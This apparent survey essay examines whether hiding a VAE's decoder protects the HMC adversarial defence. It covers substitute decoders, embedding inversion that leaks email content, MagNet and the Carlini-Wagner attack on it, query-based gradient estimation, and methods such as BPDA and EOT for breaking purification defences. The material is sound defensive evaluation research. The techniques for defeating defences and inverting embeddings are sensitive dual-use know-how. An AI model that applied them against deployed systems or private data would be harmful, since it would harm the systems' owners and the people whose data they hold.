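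What does an attacker with such an encoder still lack? In Child's model, the top-down features feed the encoder, the prior and the network that reconstructs the image. The attacker can follow these features down through the hierarchy, and lacks only the layers that turn the last of them into pixels. In the energy that the HMC defence uses for a hierarchical VAE,

U(z) = −log p(x + e|z) − log p(z₁) − log p(z₂|z₁) − …

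he can compute everything except −log p(x + e|z). That part does most to pull the code towards the received image, so its absence matters. But he has to replace a smaller piece of network than premise 2 suggests.

An attack on the topmost layer alone needs no generative parameters, since q(z₁|x) depends only on the encoder's weights. But Kuzina and colleagues attacked several of NVAE's upper layers at once, and used the top ten for the examples they show. So although they describe the attacker in their face experiments as having the encoder, that attacker already computed gradients through part of the generative network.

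This is a problem for the defence because Kuzina and colleagues' theorem leads them to favour hierarchical VAEs, whose encoders are the hardest to release without part of the decoder. A developer could still train a separate top-down network for the encoder and keep the generative one private, but this has the drawback that Vahdat and Kautz wanted to avoid.

### When the adversary has to have the decoder

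Some people protect their pictures by adding a small adversarial perturbation before posting them, so that a latent diffusion model will fail to edit or imitate them. A photographer who does this is technically the attacker, because she computes the adversarial input. The editor she wants to stop runs the model, and he can't produce a picture without a decoder.

Guo and colleagues designed a perturbation that the photographer can compute with the encoder alone, which makes up 3.39% of the model's parameters. Their method looks for the change e that brings the encoder's distribution for each coordinate of the code, with mean μ and variance σ², as close as possible to a normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed variance v, by minimising

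KL = ½ · sum over coordinates of [ (σ² + μ²)/v − 1 + ln(v/σ²) ]

This is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ² equals v. The code then has the same distribution whatever the picture shows, so it gives the denoiser no information about the picture. Researchers call this state posterior collapse, and VAEs sometimes fall into it during training.

Guo and colleagues call their method grey-box and argue that full access to the target model is unrealistic in practice. But nobody withholds the decoder from the photographer. New models appear quickly and she can't know which one an editor will use, so she targets the encoder, the part that different models are most likely to share. An attack that uses only the encoder is therefore not evidence that decoders are hard to get.

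In Qiu and colleagues' threat model, the protector knows less than the editor she is defending against. She has one latent diffusion model on her own computer and doesn't know which variant the editor has. The strongest editor knows the protection algorithm and the model she used to compute the perturbation. Qiu and colleagues contrast such editors, who run open models on personal devices, with customers of hosted services, whose operators can enforce safeguards.

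Their own protection, VOID, also partly targets the encoder. They measured how strongly five autoencoders react to small changes in the image and found that the encoder's standard deviations are about eight times as sensitive as its means. Earlier methods mostly tried to shift the means, but VOID raises the standard deviations so that the sampled codes are mostly noise. It also weakens the signal by which the text prompt guides the denoiser. The attack radius is 8/255, or about 0.03.

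The damage was measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is higher the more two collections of images differ statistically. Averaged over five image collections and six ways of editing or imitating pictures, VOID reached an FID of 365, against 113 for the best of 24 earlier methods. The editing and imitation tools had the decoder but used it without modification.

Qiu and colleagues then tested an editor who adapts the model to the protection. He can't see the original picture, so he uses the protected one, which looks almost the same, as his training target. He adds noise to its code, runs 15 denoising steps with a caption as the prompt, decodes the result and measures the pixel-by-pixel error. He propagates this error back through the whole process to adjust the encoder, the decoder and the denoiser. A second version also penalises the encoder for the unusual variances that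 VOID relies on.

| Editor | FID, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FID, Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary editing (SDEdit), no adaptation | 299 | 301 |
| Retrains encoder, decoder and denoiser | 247 | 199 |
| The same, with a penalty on unusual variances | 219 | 176 |

Retraining took between 1.7 and 2.4 hours and about 79 gigabytes of memory on a single data-centre graphics processor. It clearly weakened the protection, though Qiu and colleagues report that the edited pictures were still badly blurred. By their figures, an existing countermeasure called DiffShortcut was more effective, reducing VOID's score under ordinary editing from 299 to 113. Smooth, the best of the earlier protections on average, scored 121 on the same pictures with no countermeasure, and Qiu and colleagues consider Smooth's protection inadequate. DiffShortcut reduces Smooth's score too, to 77. These results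 don't justify concluding that VOID stops every editor who knows about it.

An editor of this kind has more power than a white-box attacker on the HMC defence, who can read the decoder's parameters but can't change the copy the defender runs. Both have the decoder, though, and in every realistic version of the image-protection problem, the adversary has one.

### Where an owner could keep the decoder private

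The hidden-decoder assumption fits best when a company builds a product around a public encoder and keeps everything else on its own servers. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies this situation for image classifiers. The attacker gets an encoder from a public platform and looks for changes to images that will mislead any product built on it, without knowing what the product does. The defender has the same encoder and fully controls the parts that come after it.

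An attack designed without knowledge of the product can do real damage. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier defence against such an attack, which could cut accuracy from 82% to 36% when the defence was absent. The defence raised accuracy under attack to 62% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 69%. It is reasonable to test defences against attackers of this kind, as Kuzina and colleagues did.

In Lei and colleagues' own defence, the defender retrains two public encoders on adversarial examples and privately trains a third on clean images. The defence combines them, giving more weight to whichever is more confident about the input. Like the decoder in the HMC defence, the private encoder affects the result, and the assumed attacker doesn't have it.

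This doesn't carry over directly to decoders, because the public encoders that Lei and colleagues tested come from methods such as SimCLR and DINO, which learn from unlabelled images and don't train a decoder. To run the HMC defence on such an encoder, a product owner would first have to train a decoder for it. That decoder would be private from the start, so premise 2 would hold. But the owner would have built it from a public encoder and a collection of images, and an attacker can try to do the same.

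If the developer of a VAE published the encoder and kept the decoder, companies that built products on the encoder would lack the decoder too. They could run the HMC defence with the original decoder only if they obtained it under some agreement, and each copy would increase the risk of a leak.

A service that runs on a server may withhold the encoder as well as the decoder. An embedding service, for example, takes an image and returns its code, which customers can use for search or classification. Customers have neither the encoder's parameters nor the decoder, if there is one, so an attacker can't compute exact gradients through any part of the service. The tests of Kuzina and colleagues give the attacker the encoder, which is more access than he would have here.

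The same is true of anomaly detection, which Kuzina and colleagues mention as an application that especially needs robust codes. A VAE can flag an image as unusual when the decoder assigns it a low probability, which requires the encoder and decoder to be in the same place. Outsiders have neither if the detector runs on a company's server, but anyone who buys a camera that does its own checking has both, though the buyer may have to break some protection to read them.

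In data compression, their other example, whether the decoder can be withheld depends on the system. If two people exchange pictures as latent codes, each needs a decoder to see what the other has sent, so the decoder is on every device. But if a network of cameras sends codes to a central server, the decoder can stay on the server, though an attacker might get hold of an encoder in the field.

The HMC defence doesn't work in this arrangement as it stands. To compute the energy U(z), the defender needs the received image x + e as well as the decoder, and the server receives only the code. The camera could send the image too, but that would defeat the purpose of compressing it. Or it could run the defence itself before sending the code, but then it would need its own copy of the decoder.

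That leaves systems in which the complete image reaches a server that holds both networks, and the attacker knows the encoder from somewhere else. Even there, the decoder may not stay private for as long as the owner uses it. The owner may offer the product offline, and an app that runs the defence on a phone has to include the decoder. An employee or business partner may leak the file, possibly without the owner noticing. The developer may also publish the complete model later, for instance after replacing it with a newer one, while products built on the old one are still running.

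The table sorts these cases by who has each network's parameters. "Users" are the people who run the model on their own devices.

| Deployment | Who holds the encoder | Who holds the decoder | How sure that is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVAE with its published weights | anyone | anyone | Certain: Kuzina and colleagues used the public files |
| Very deep VAE | anyone | anyone | Very sure: Child released code and trained models |
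| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 on a personal computer | users | users | Certain: Qiu and colleagues retrained both networks |
| FLUX.2 Klein on a personal computer | users | users | Fairly sure: local editing requires both |
| Top-down hierarchical VAE, encoder released alone | anyone | anyone has the shared layers, the developer has the rest | Sure about the sharing; such a release is hypothetical |
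| Hosted image editor | operator | operator | Likely, unless the operator uses a public autoencoder |
| Embedding service | operator | operator, if there is a decoder | Likely, unless the model is public |
| Anomaly detection on a server | operator | operator | Likely, unless the model is public |
| Anomaly detection inside a device | whoever has the device | whoever has the device | Fairly sure, though extracting the files may be hard |
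| Compression between users' devices | users | users | Sure: receivers need the decoder |
| Cameras that send codes to a server | whoever has a camera | operator | Plausible, but the HMC defence would need the image or a decoder in the camera |
| Public encoder in a private product | anyone | product owner, if it has trained a decoder | Lei and colleagues describe the setting for classifiers; the private decoder is hypothetical |

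## What an attacker can do without the decoder

An attacker without the decoder may still be able to account for the HMC defence, contrary to premise 3, because they may not need exact gradients through it. They can train their own decoder, build the attack on a copy of the defended system and transfer it to the deployed one, or learn from the deployed system's outputs.

Most attacks on the digit classifiers that Kuzina and colleagues tested succeeded without accounting for the defence, so an attacker has little need to adapt to it there. He has more reason to adapt if he wants to corrupt reconstructions, which the defence protects much better.

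### Training a substitute decoder

Suppose the attacker has the encoder and a collection of images like those the VAE learned from. The KL part of the ELBO, the VAE's training objective, contains no decoder parameters. If the encoder stays fixed, this part is a constant, and only the reconstruction term depends on the decoder. (The same goes for a β-VAE, where β multiplies the constant.) With a Gaussian decoder g that has variance v in each of D pixels, the reconstruction term is

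−E‖x − g(z)‖² / 2v − (D/2) log(2πv)

Whatever v is, the best g is the one with the smallest average squared error, which the attacker can find by ordinary regression. He encodes his images, draws a code for each, and trains a network to predict the image from the code. He needs no labels and no contact with the owner.

To see what this regression converges to, write m(z) for the average of the images that could have received the code z. For any decoder g,

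E‖x − g(z)‖² = E‖x − m(z)‖² + E‖m(z) − g(z)‖²

because the cross term averages to zero for every z. Only the last part depends on g, and it is zero when g equals m. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015), which describes training networks to predict images from their features, calls this average the "expected pre-image".

The owner's decoder solves the same problem. If joint training has gone well, it is close to the best decoder for the final encoder, so it also approximates m. The encoder and the data together determine m, and networks with quite different weights can approximate it, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the owner's weights, which would differ in every training run.

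In the linear model used earlier, the attacker doesn't even need images. An exact encoder for that model outputs a mean a·x and a variance V, where

a = w / (s² + ‖w‖²) and V = s² / (s² + ‖w‖²)

Solving for the decoder gives ‖w‖ = (1 − V)/‖a‖ and s² = V‖w‖²/(1 − V), with w pointing in the same direction as a. In the one-pixel example, a is 0.8 and V is 0.2, so w = 1 and s² = 0.25, which are exactly the decoder's values. Real encoders are neither linear nor exact, but a good encoder still contains much of the information its owner hoped to withhold.

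### Where the substitute falls short

The average m(z) depends on which images are averaged. Suppose a code records the shape of a digit but not its colour. If the attacker has only red digits, his decoder makes every digit red, while the owner's produces a mixture of all the colours in the original data. Attacks also often produce codes that ordinary images rarely receive, and the two decoders can disagree badly on these codes because neither was trained on examples of them.

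The attacker also doesn't know the noise level v. He can find g without it, but the energy U(z) uses v to weigh the match with the image against the prior. If the owner fitted v during training, its best value is the average squared error per pixel, which the attacker can estimate with his own decoder. If the owner set v by hand, the attacker has to guess it or infer it from the encoder's variances. In the one-pixel example, an attacker who assumes s² = 0.01 when it is 0.25 gets a posterior centred at 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the correct values are 0.80 and 0.45.

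No decoder can recover detail that the code doesn't record. If half the images with a given code have a white pixel at some position and half have a black one, a decoder trained by regression outputs grey there. This blur doesn't disadvantage the attacker if the owner has an ordinary VAE, because the owner's decoder has the same blur, but it can if the owner used a different loss. *RAE-AR* (2026), for example, trains decoders on a mixture of absolute pixel error, a perceptual loss and an adversarial loss. Absolute error favours the median over the mean, and the adversarial loss favours a sharp guess over a blurred average.

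In the linear model, if the Euclidean length of the change is limited, the most damaging change points along w. An attacker who aims along an imperfect substitute w′ gets a fraction of the full effect equal to the cosine of the angle between w and w′. If the cosine is 0.9, he loses a tenth of the effect, or has to make the change 11% larger to compensate. If it is 0.5, he has to double the change.

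### How well inversion works today

The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how to train a decoder for an encoder that came without one. The method is to freeze a pretrained encoder, such as DINO, and train a decoder to minimise the reconstruction error.

*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that decoders trained on frozen encoders reconstruct images at least as well as Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder were trained together. The quality was about the same for the small, base and large versions of DINOv2. *RAE-AR* uses the same method with encoders trained in very different ways, including one trained on captioned images and one trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

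Some encoders are easier to invert than others. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) compared many encoders and found that reconstructions were better from those that take larger images and from those trained on purely visual objectives. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) improved reconstruction by combining an encoder's last few layers. Combining layers would help an attacker recover a picture, but it is less useful for imitating a particular decoder, because the substitute decoder has to accept the same codes as the original.

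The codes in this work are much larger than those of a small VAE. *RAE-AR* turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 vectors, whereas the MNIST codes of Kuzina and colleagues have 64 numbers. Even if a substitute decoder reconstructs images convincingly, its gradients may not point the same way as the original decoder's. Still, anyone with suitable images can now get a working decoder for a public encoder.

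Work on text suggests that an attacker doesn't need full access to the encoder. A text encoder represents a passage as a vector, called an embedding. In *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) assume an attacker who has someone else's embedding and can submit texts to the encoder, but can't see its parameters. An earlier method, vec2text, had to train a separate inverter for each encoder, which took five million queries and two days on four graphics processors.

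Zhang and colleagues' method, ZSinvert, recovers text from an embedding without the decoder. A language model generates possible continuations of a sentence, and the program keeps the 30 versions whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. A correction model then improves the wording. It was trained for ten minutes on output from one encoder and also worked for three others. Recovering a passage took 90 seconds, and its word overlap with the original (the F1 score) was between 50 and 60 out of 100.

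On a collection of company emails, more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked information for every encoder tested. This measure is lenient because Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether a reconstruction revealed anything about the email. They also used only the first 32 tokens of each text.

*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) reviews attack methods up to Zero2Text, a 2026 attack that needs no leaked data and no training in advance. All of them require either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings, so an owner who can keep both private is much safer. Hiding which public encoder a product uses is weaker protection, because the paper also shows that an attacker can identify a search system's encoder from a list of candidates just by looking at which documents the system returns.

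### MagNet, a defence with hidden autoencoders

The closest precedent for the hidden-decoder assumption is *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence for image classifiers that uses autoencoders trained on clean images. A detector rejects images that an autoencoder reproduces badly. A reformer passes the remaining images through an autoencoder before classification, which is meant to leave out the adversarial change.

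Meng and Chen found that an attacker with all the parameters could defeat the reformer completely, and thought such an attacker would be very difficult to stop. They therefore proposed a grey-box model in which the attacker knows the classifier, the design of the defence and its training data, but not the parameters of the autoencoders. They compared this to cryptography, where security depends on a secret key. The defender would train many different autoencoders and pick one at random.

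To test this, they trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a penalty for resembling each other. Attacks computed on one autoencoder reduced accuracy to about 0% when the defender used the same one, but left it above 90% when the defender used another. When the defender chose at random, accuracy was about 81%, as expected if the attacker succeeds only by guessing the right autoencoder, since seven-eighths of 92.7% is about 81%.

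The attacks in this test had two weaknesses. Each aimed at a single autoencoder, and each used the lowest confidence setting, so it could stop as soon as the classifier was only just wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, fixed both. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, all different from the defender's 16, and looked for an altered image x′ that would fool all of them together by minimising

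‖x′ − x‖² + c · (sum of classifier losses) + d · (sum of detector losses)

The attack uses one classifier loss for each reformer, which keeps falling until the wrong class leads by a set margin. Each detector loss measures how far the image exceeds the detector's threshold. The attackers made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, to leave the altered images some margin below the defender's thresholds. After 10,000 rounds of gradient descent, they submitted the altered images to the defended classifier.

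| Images | Attacks that beat MagNet | Average distortion without a defence | Average distortion with MagNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The distortion, measured as the Euclidean length of the change, rose by 37% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10. Even after this increase, the CIFAR-10 distortion was only about 2 of the 255 brightness steps in a typical pixel. The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, which is usually harder than causing any error. Carlini and Wagner did not tune their settings and expected that tuning would reduce the distortion. Some of the increase is probably due to the defence itself, and an attacker with the real parameters would face that part too.

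*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that an attacker can get past MagNet without knowing that there is a defence. Its attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. Carlini and Wagner's standard attack fails under the same conditions, so a defence's success against one unsuspecting attacker is weak evidence that it will stop another.

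MagNet's attacker knows the training data, so this case doesn't show what happens when an attacker has to collect his own. MagNet also runs each image through a small network once, whereas the HMC defence makes thousands of random moves, so the success rates against MagNet don't carry over to it. But Carlini and Wagner's advice from this case still applies. They recommend that anyone who claims security against a grey-box attacker compute attacks on a copy of the defence. For the HMC defence, that would mean training a substitute decoder, using it to build attacks that account for the sampling, and trying them on the original.

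### When the attacker prepares for the wrong defence

There is also evidence that hiding parts of a defence from the attacker can make an attack much weaker. Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021), in *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, compared four defences built from autoencoders. One cleans the image with a denoising autoencoder, one compresses it, and two combine these steps. They attacked each defence with full knowledge of its parameters, then tried the same altered images on the other defences and on the classifier with no defence.

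The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 with an attack that Carlini and Wagner had designed, built to defeat the denoising autoencoder.

| Defence in place | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising autoencoder | 89% | 7% |
| Denoising, then compression | 85% | 83% |
| Denoising autoencoder's code given to the classifier | 83% | 81% |
| Compression only | 85% | 84% |
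| None | 90% | 90% |

An attacker who guessed the wrong defence barely reduced accuracy. Attacking several possible defences at once was less effective than attacking the right one alone. On Fashion MNIST, attacks on only the bare classifier or only the denoiser reduced accuracy to 7% and 11% respectively, but an attack on both left it at 46% and 48%. Mahfuz and colleagues conclude that an owner should keep several defences and choose one at random for each test, with no defence as one of the options.

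These results are compatible with Carlini and Wagner's success against 32 autoencoders at once, because the attacks were set up differently. The attacks in the table look for the smallest change that works, in at most 400 rounds and with mostly default settings. Such a change barely crosses one system's decision boundary and easily falls short of another's, as happened with Meng and Chen's low-confidence attacks. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 rounds, required misclassification by a margin, and accepted larger changes.

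Mahfuz and colleagues' study also involves a different kind of uncertainty, because its attacker is wrong about the type of defence. Under the hidden-decoder assumption, the attacker may know the type, for example from a published paper, and lack only the parameters. The study's results are strong evidence that keeping an attacker uncertain about the type helps the defender, but weaker evidence that hiding a decoder does. They do show that an attacker who wants his attack to transfer has to plan for that.

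### Attacks made on a public encoder

An attacker can sometimes ignore everything after the encoder. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker has a public encoder but doesn't know what data it was trained on or what products use it for. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a network to produce a single pattern to add to any image. The training loss favours patterns that move an image's code far from its original position and change the image's fine texture, and it penalises large changes to the image.

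The experiments covered fourteen encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the attacker's own images. Depending on the encoder, the attack's success rate ranged from 57% to 94% when the product also classified CIFAR-10 images, and from 30% to 72% when it classified images from STL-10, another dataset. In both cases, the attack succeeded least often against the encoder trained with SimCLR.

In 2026, Lei and colleagues describe these attacks as effective even after a product's owner fine-tunes the encoder for a specific task. Their defence uses encoders trained by different methods, because a weakness shared by all of them is harder for an attacker to find. Meng and Chen train diverse autoencoders for a similar reason.

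Zhou and colleagues used AdvEncoder to attack products that pass the encoder's output to another model without correcting it. The HMC defence corrects the output first, so AdvEncoder would probably succeed less often against it than in their tests.

### Learning from the system's answers

An attacker can also work out how to change an image by trying small changes and comparing the outputs. Suppose the system returns the probability L that it gives to the correct class. The attacker picks a random direction u and a small step h, submits both x + hu and x − hu, and calculates

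slope along u ≈ ( L(x + hu) − L(x − hu) ) / 2h

The attacker then multiplies each direction by the slope measured along it and averages over many directions to estimate the gradient. He can also measure the slope for each pixel separately, which for an MNIST image takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries per step, or about 78,000 for a 50-step attack. If the system returns only a label, he can start from an image on the border between two labels and record which small changes change the label. An attacker who has the encoder can save queries by trying only directions to which the encoder is sensitive.

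Randomness in the defence means this takes many more queries. The HMC defence draws a new starting code and new momenta each time, so the same image can get different answers. Suppose the answers to the two submissions differ by 0.01 on average, while the answers to a single image vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 14 times the average difference the attacker is trying to measure. To bring the standard error down to 0.005, the attacker has to submit the pair 800 times, for a total of 1,600 queries. A system without randomness would need only two. Doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the number of queries.

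At the speeds Kuzina and colleagues measured for 500 HMC steps, the 1,600 queries needed to find the direction of a single attack step would take 80 seconds on their MNIST model and 14 hours on NVAE. An owner who limits queries or watches for near-identical images could probably stop the attack well before it finished.

But the attacker can reduce the number of queries he needs. With a substitute decoder, he can prepare several candidate images offline and submit them to see which ones work. If the defence chooses its decoder at random, he can also resubmit the same image until it meets one that it fools. For example, suppose MagNet chooses randomly among eight autoencoders for each submission, and the attacker has the parameters of one of them. He has about a 90% chance of meeting that autoencoder at least once in 17 tries.

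If a system returns reconstructions, an attacker can also use them to train a substitute decoder. He encodes an image himself and pairs the code with the picture the system returns. The pairs are only approximate, because the HMC defence moves the code before decoding it, but the pictures come from the owner's decoder, which reduces the problem of having different training data from the owner. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, researchers have already copied commercial text encoders in this way, using only their outputs to train local copies that keep most of the originals' search performance.

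### The price of a missing decoder

Premise 3 is false if it means that an attacker without the decoder can't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knows the method and has the encoder and similar images can adapt, but he has to do a training run and then probably make somewhat larger changes to each image. In the MagNet case, the changes were at most 50% larger. He also can't confirm offline that an attack will work on the real system, but he can check with a few queries.

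Attacking is much harder for someone who has no suitable images, doesn't know which defence is in use, or can see only the outputs of a randomised system that limits queries. Most of these difficulties arise because the owner also keeps the data, the method or the encoder private, and hiding the decoder adds little to them.

Kuzina and colleagues did not measure how much less effective an attack on the HMC defence is with a substitute decoder than with the real one. They tested only an attacker who ignores the sampling and one who has the real decoder. A substitute that is good enough for MagNet's single pass might be too crude for HMC's long random chain. But if even the attacker with the real decoder usually fails, the quality of the substitute hardly matters.

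## How attacks are computed through a generative defence

An attacker who has every network in a defence can still fail to compute a good attack, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. This has happened repeatedly with defences that clean images by running a generator, an optimisation or a sampler. Most of their designers gave the attacker every part of the defence, but the attacks they ran were too weak.

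Ordinary classifiers are easy to attack because backpropagation gives their exact gradient in a single pass. A generative defence may not allow this, for several reasons that all apply to the HMC defence. It runs the decoder about 10,000 times for each MNIST image, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep the intermediate values of every pass in memory. Its accept-or-reject check is a yes-or-no decision without a useful derivative. It also draws new random momenta on each run, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way in the next.

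Long computations also cause numerical trouble, because each step multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.99 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00004 of its original size, and a factor of 1.01 makes it about 21,000 times larger.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that leave the attacker without a useful gradient. Adversarial images still exist close to the original, but an attacker who follows the gradient doesn't reach them. The paper distinguishes shattered gradients (missing or wrong, for example because of rounding), stochastic gradients (which vary with the defence's random choices), and vanishing or exploding gradients (which come from very long computations).

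Several symptoms give such a defence away:

- An attack that takes one large step beats one that takes many small steps.
- An attack that makes no use of the defence's gradients beats one that does.
- Random search finds harmful images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger attack radius doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the change. An attacker with no limit could swap in a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.

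Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel's brightness into a row of zeros and ones, showed the second symptom. With adversarial training added, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031 against its designers' white-box attack. But images the designers computed on a different model, without the defence's gradients, lowered its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then reduced it to 30% with a better attack.

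That was one of nine defences Athalye and colleagues examined, all from papers accepted at the same 2018 machine learning conference and all supposedly robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using the methods described next.

### A stand-in for the backward pass

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards and replaces it with something differentiable when computing the gradient. Let g be the purification step, f the classifier and L the loss. A purifier is supposed to return nearly the image it received, so the simplest stand-in is the identity, which returns its input unchanged:

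gradient of L(f(g(x))) ≈ gradient of L(f(u)) with respect to u, taken at u = g(x)

If the identity is too crude an approximation of g, the attacker picks another differentiable function h that behaves like g and multiplies the gradient at u by the derivative of h.

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth and the loss is the square of the result. The pixel starts at 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, so the loss is 0.25. The true derivative is zero, because a tiny change doesn't alter the rounded value. If the attacker differentiates the rounding step as though it were the identity, the derivative is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the attacker brightens the pixel to increase the loss. After one step of 0.02, the pixel is at 0.54 and still rounds to 0.5. After a second step, it is at 0.56 and rounds to 0.6, which raises the loss to 0.36.

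The forward pass has to use the real defence. If the attacker used the identity in both the forward and backward passes, he would calculate a loss of 0.29 at 0.54 and might stop there, although the real loss would still be 0.25. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defence in both passes made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a generative defence discussed below.

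The choice of stand-in also affects the strength of the attack. In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) describe a defence that reduces each image patch to the signs of its 15 strongest components, which a decoder then turns into an input for the classifier. When they attacked it, they found that a smooth approximation of the sign step produced stronger attacks than the identity. Starting the attack from 100 random points instead of 10 had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 45% to 35% in the version that keeps one component per patch. Against their strongest attack on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the 15-component version kept 37% accuracy, compared with 43% for an adversarially trained classifier. Their defence did better than that classifier when they limited the Euclidean length of the change instead.

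### Averaging over the defence's randomness

If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker can aim at the average loss over all the transformations it might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so he runs the defence k times and computes

gradient ≈ (1/k) · sum of the gradients of L(f(tᵢ(x))), for i = 1 to k

Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Suppose the derivative with respect to a pixel's brightness is +3 in 40% of runs and −1 in 60%. The average is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the attacker should brighten the pixel, but the derivative from a single run has the wrong sign 60% of the time. An average over 20 runs has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time.

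The attacker doesn't need to know which random numbers the defence will draw, only how it draws them. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018) proposed defences that transform the image, including image quilting, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Their strongest defences kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and they considered it crucial that the attacker has no access to the random choices. Athalye and colleagues, without that access, reduced accuracy to zero by combining EOT with BPDA.

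Averaging is much easier here than in attacks that use only a system's answers, because an attacker with his own copy of the defence gets a derivative for every pixel from each run, and no owner can limit how often he runs it.

### Long chains in little memory

Many purifiers repeat a step D that turns one image into a slightly cleaner one, using fresh noise n each time, so that the image after step t is x_t = D(x_{t−1}, n_t). By the chain rule, the attacker can work backwards one step at a time:

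∂L/∂x_{t−1} = ∂L/∂x_t · ∂D(x_{t−1}, n_t)/∂x_{t−1}

To compute the gradient through the defence, the attacker needs the intermediate values inside the network D at every step, and these take up far more memory than the images. Gradient checkpointing saves only the image and the noise from each step. During the backward pass, the program reruns one step, computes its derivative, discards the intermediate values and moves to the previous step.

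For example, suppose each step squares a number, and the chain runs 0.9 → 0.81 → 0.6561 → 0.4305. The derivative of a square is twice its input, so the program can compute the exact derivative from the saved numbers alone by multiplying 2 × 0.6561, 2 × 0.81 and 2 × 0.9, which gives 3.83 after rounding.

If the network's intermediate values for one step take up 100 megabytes, storing them for 1,500 steps takes 150 gigabytes. With checkpointing, the program needs 100 megabytes plus the saved images, which take up less than 20 megabytes for CIFAR-10.

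Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested checkpointing on a purifier that runs for 1,500 steps. Standard backpropagation ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps. With checkpointing, memory use stayed constant, but the attack took about twice as long.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, from 2018, uses a generative model that assigns a probability to each pixel given the pixels before it. The defence moves the image towards more probable pixel values, within a small distance of the image it received. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.031. It had ruled out an attack through the whole process because this needed too much computation and the gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, with the identity function replacing the defence in the backward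 pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%. The attacker had the generative model in both tests, so the 37-point difference came from the weakness of the original attacks rather than from secrecy. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier didn't make it more robust.

Defense-GAN, from the same year, has a generator G that turns a latent code into an image, much as a decoder does. To classify an image x, the defence uses gradient descent to find the code z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then classifies G(z) instead. It relies on G producing only clean-looking images.

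Its designers attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much it could change the input, this attack succeeded in only 30% of cases against the weakest version and less than 5% against the strongest. An unlimited attack should nearly always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack had failed because of its gradients.

They avoided the search by looking for harmful images among those G can produce, minimising

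‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

where L is small when the classifier is wrong. This needs a gradient through G only once per step. It worked every time on MNIST, with changes of average Euclidean length 2.1, against 1.45 for the undefended classifier. If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would return these images unchanged and the classifier would get them wrong.

The search is imperfect and often moves the image slightly, which is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time with changes of length up to about 4. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy against this attack because of the search's imprecision, and there is no reason to expect that accuracy to last if somebody improves the search or the attack.

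### Diffusion purification

DiffPure (2022) adds enough noise to the incoming image to mask an adversarial change, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), they used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and estimated the gradients from an augmented differential equation. This technique, the adjoint method, saves memory by solving a second equation backwards instead of storing the steps, but its gradients are only approximate.

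Lee and Kim (2023) re-evaluated diffusion purification and recommended PGD with EOT. Later researchers, including Kassis, Hengartner and Yu in *DiffBreak* (2024), strengthened the attacks. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer diffusion defence, cites Lee and Kim's results as evidence that the adjoint method can overstate accuracy, and follows their protocol with 20 runs per gradient.

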